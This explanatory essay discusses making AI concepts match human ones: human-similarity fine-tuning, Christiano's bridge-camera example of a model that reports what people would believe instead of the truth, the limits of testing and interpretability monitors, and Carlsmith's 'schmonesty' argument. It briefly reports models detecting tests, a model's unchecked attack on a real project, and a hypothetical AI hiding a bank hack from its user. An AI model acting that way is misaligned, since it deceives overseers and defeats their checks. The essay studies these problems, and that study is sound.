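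The researchers started with an existing collection of human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong. They adjusted the representations of a large network until its choices, and its uncertainty about them, resembled people's. This teacher network gave the human answer to 61.7 percent of new questions. The best possible score was about 66.7 percent, because people disagree with one another. The researchers then used the teacher to sort a much larger set of photographs into groups, choose sets of three and estimate how people would judge them. Finally, they fine-tuned other networks to match these estimates. They used the teacher's estimates because paying people to judge that many pictures would have been too expensive.

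To test the results, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new human judgments at several levels of detail. On broad comparisons, the original networks chose the human answer 36 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. After fine-tuning, they chose it 66 to 69 percent of the time, higher than the 62 percent agreement among the participants.

That doesn't make the networks more human than people, because the correct answer was whichever one most participants gave. If three out of five people pick the trout, a network that picks the trout always matches the majority, but it matches a randomly chosen participant only 60 percent of the time.

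The networks also became less certain about questions people answered slowly. On broad comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between about 0 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

More importantly, the training changed how the networks generalized. The researchers gave each network one labeled picture per category and had it classify new pictures. Fine-tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and picture set, and in one case multiplied it by 2.7. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that networks often misclassify and people find easier. This is good evidence that human similarity judgments can give a network a more useful inductive bias, even for tasks the judgments didn't cover.

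But eight of the 40 combinations did not improve. On fine distinctions within a category, the networks reached only 59 to 63 percent, compared with a ceiling of about 66 percent. They learned from the teacher's imitation of people, so they could also pick up the teacher's mistakes. The method also teaches only one set of similarities, while people judge similarity differently depending on the question.

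People can answer odd-one-out questions at a glance, which gives these questions an advantage over instructions. Asking people for judgments is harder when a system knows something about the situation that they don't.

### Getting a system to report what it knows

Developers could train a system to answer questions about the world in ordinary language, so that people could find out by asking whether it had misunderstood something. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described a difficulty with this plan, part of a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge here is what a system has worked out but people can't readily see.

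Suppose a system manages traffic on a bridge. It receives pictures from a camera and readings from thousands of weight sensors in the roadway, which no person can interpret. Its operators train it by asking "Is the bridge clear?" on 10,000 occasions and grading each answer by looking at the camera picture. At least two ways of answering would earn a perfect grade:

- An honest translator works out what is on the bridge and expresses it in human terms.
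- A predictor works out what the camera shows and gives the answer that a person looking at the picture would give.

Let s be the system's own account of the situation, c(s) the same situation described in human concepts, O(s) the camera's picture, and H(O(s)) what a person would conclude from that picture. The translator reports c(s) and the predictor reports H(O(s)). The two reports match whenever the picture gives a true impression.

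One night the camera freezes while the bridge is empty, and ten minutes later a truck overturns on it. The system can detect the truck from the weight sensors. The translator answers that a truck is blocking the bridge. The predictor answers that the bridge is clear, because the picture still shows an empty road. An operator sending an ambulance over the bridge needs the translator, but nothing in the 10,000 graded answers favored it over the predictor.

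More training might not help. If a night like this occurs during training and nobody notices the frozen camera, the operators will mark the translator's answer wrong. They can add cases in which they later discovered a fault, which would rule out a predictor that relies on the picture alone, but not one that predicts what people will say after reading the accident report. That predictor and the translator give different answers only when nobody ever discovers the fault, so the operators can't tell them apart by grading their answers.

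What the system learns then depends on its inductive bias. The translator must convert the system's concepts into human ones, which may be complicated. The predictor only needs to know how people interpret pictures, and a model trained on human writing may already have learned much of that. Christiano worried that the predictor could therefore be simpler, but he was not confident. A concept such as "clear" may well be a natural latent variable. A translation would then exist, but training might not find it.

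One of several remedies Christiano considered is to add more kinds of sensors, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, so that predicting what people would conclude from all of them becomes harder than translating what the AI knows. This works only if the sensors are harder to fool than to build, which may not be true.

Another way to secure a match is to require similar answers in similar situations. If a second night differed only by a visible glitch in the frozen picture, the truck would still be on the bridge, so the translator would give the same answer, but the predictor's answer would jump from "the bridge is clear" to "the camera is broken". Developers could penalize such jumps if they knew which of the system's internal states represented nearly identical situations, but Christiano saw no good way to learn that.

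Even an honest translation can leave things out. If a system knows about bacteria and its users have no such concept, it can tell them that Alice is coughing but not why. Christiano first thought this was a severe problem but tentatively concluded it was manageable, because things people can't understand do harm mainly through consequences they can understand.

Current models often give useful reports, as Mythos 5 usually did when AISI's researchers asked it about harm. But the researchers already knew the right answer, so they could tell the report was correct.

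### Testing and looking inside

Tests can uncover many mismatches, but a system that passes them all may still have others. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the chance is about 5 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, 3,000 flawless tests therefore can't rule out a failure rate of almost one in a thousand. A system that handles a million requests a day could then make nearly a thousand such mistakes daily, and possibly more if the requests differ from the tests.

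Testers can find more failures by trying unusual and difficult cases, but they can't test a case nobody has imagined. Test results are also less certain when models detect that they are being tested, as several did in AISI's simulations.

Looking inside a network can reveal a mismatch before it causes mistakes. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to associate the word "wolf" with the snow in the background. It would pass any test that used only photographs of wolves in snow and other animals on grass. But researchers can make a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. If the map highlighted the snow, they would know that the classifier might not recognize a wolf on a beach.

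A large language model is much harder to inspect. In a December 2026 update on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. The team has made more progress in translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

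These translations also need checking. A program that turns internal activity into text could produce a plausible description instead of a true one, much as the predictor does. Researchers can test the program on facts they have planted in a model, but they must then assume that it works equally well on what the model worked out for itself. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

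### Whether a match is necessary

None of these methods can guarantee a match in advance, but some researchers doubt that safety requires one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, argues this in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that AI systems will develop strange motivations, and that a superintelligent system with such motivations would create a future that people consider worthless. Carlsmith finds strange motivations plausible but doesn't think disaster follows from them.

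Carlsmith's essay is about what AI systems want, but it also bears on their concepts. He calls a motivation human-like if it is built from human-like concepts, whether or not any person has it. An AI's desire to fill the world with paperclips would be human-like in this sense if the AI meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do.

Carlsmith's main comparison is with image classifiers. Someone can alter a photo of a cat so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person wouldn't, which suggests that the classifier's concept of a cat differs from ours. Yet the classifier may still identify cats reliably enough for everyday use, even in kinds of pictures it wasn't trained on. Similarly, an AI could have a concept Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs in some other cases. An AI that cared about schmonesty would still be safe if those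 cases never came up, or if its behavior in them did little harm. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little, and we trust many people anyway.

How close a match has to be depends on what the system does with the concept. Recognizing cats requires a looser match than producing the most cat-like image possible. Suppose an AI's concept of a good plan differs from ours for one plan in a million. If it checks a single plan a person has proposed, the difference will rarely matter. If it searches a billion plans for the one it rates highest, it will misjudge about a thousand, and any it greatly overrates are likely to rank highest. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and reject dangerous actions, rather than systems that shape the whole future according to their own idea of what is good.

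Christiano took a similar position in an online discussion about whether an AI can safely learn to be helpful and keep its user in control. Another participant argued that an AI needs human representations to generalize as a human does, and that it must generalize that way to be safe on sufficiently open-ended tasks. The participant made an exception for narrow tasks such as playing Go and proving theorems.

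One of the participant's examples was an awkward friend who goes on dates with clever replies written on slips of paper and reads from them. It is easy to persuade the friend to leave the slips at home, but much harder to explain what was wrong with them in a way that also prevents similar mistakes.

Christiano replied that such examples show how much people know without being able to state it, but don't show that an AI must share their representations to be safe. He argued that an AI that wants to help will seldom cause a catastrophe through a subtle misunderstanding. For instance, it could notice that a permanent and binding agreement is a serious matter, and ask its user first, without knowing exactly which agreements the user would accept.

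They also discussed an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would consider this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a capable system would probably avoid. Hiding the hack to keep the user from objecting would be a different kind of failure.

This means safety requires less agreement, but still some, because an AI can only ask at the right moment if it recognizes which decisions people would consider serious. The two participants disagreed mainly about how common serious but well-meant mistakes would be, and neither had data on that. Mythos 5's attack on a real project shows that a capable model can act without checking when its developers would plainly have wanted it to check first. But the model may not have been trying to do what they wanted, so this may not have been a well-meant mistake.

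A system with unfamiliar concepts is also harder to predict in new cases, as Carlsmith concedes. People can estimate what an honest person will do in an unprecedented situation by asking what honesty requires. If an AI instead cares about "schmonesty", an unfamiliar concept resembling honesty, they can only extrapolate from its past behavior. Its concepts may also change as it learns. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI whose concept of lying depends on one theory of physics and stops applying properly once the AI adopts another.

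To reduce this uncertainty, Carlsmith suggests that developers increase a system's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm. They would then test it thoroughly and give it more freedom without changing it further. The new situations would still differ from the tests, but the system would be the same. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motivations, and hopes that earlier, less capable systems can help researchers find an alternative.
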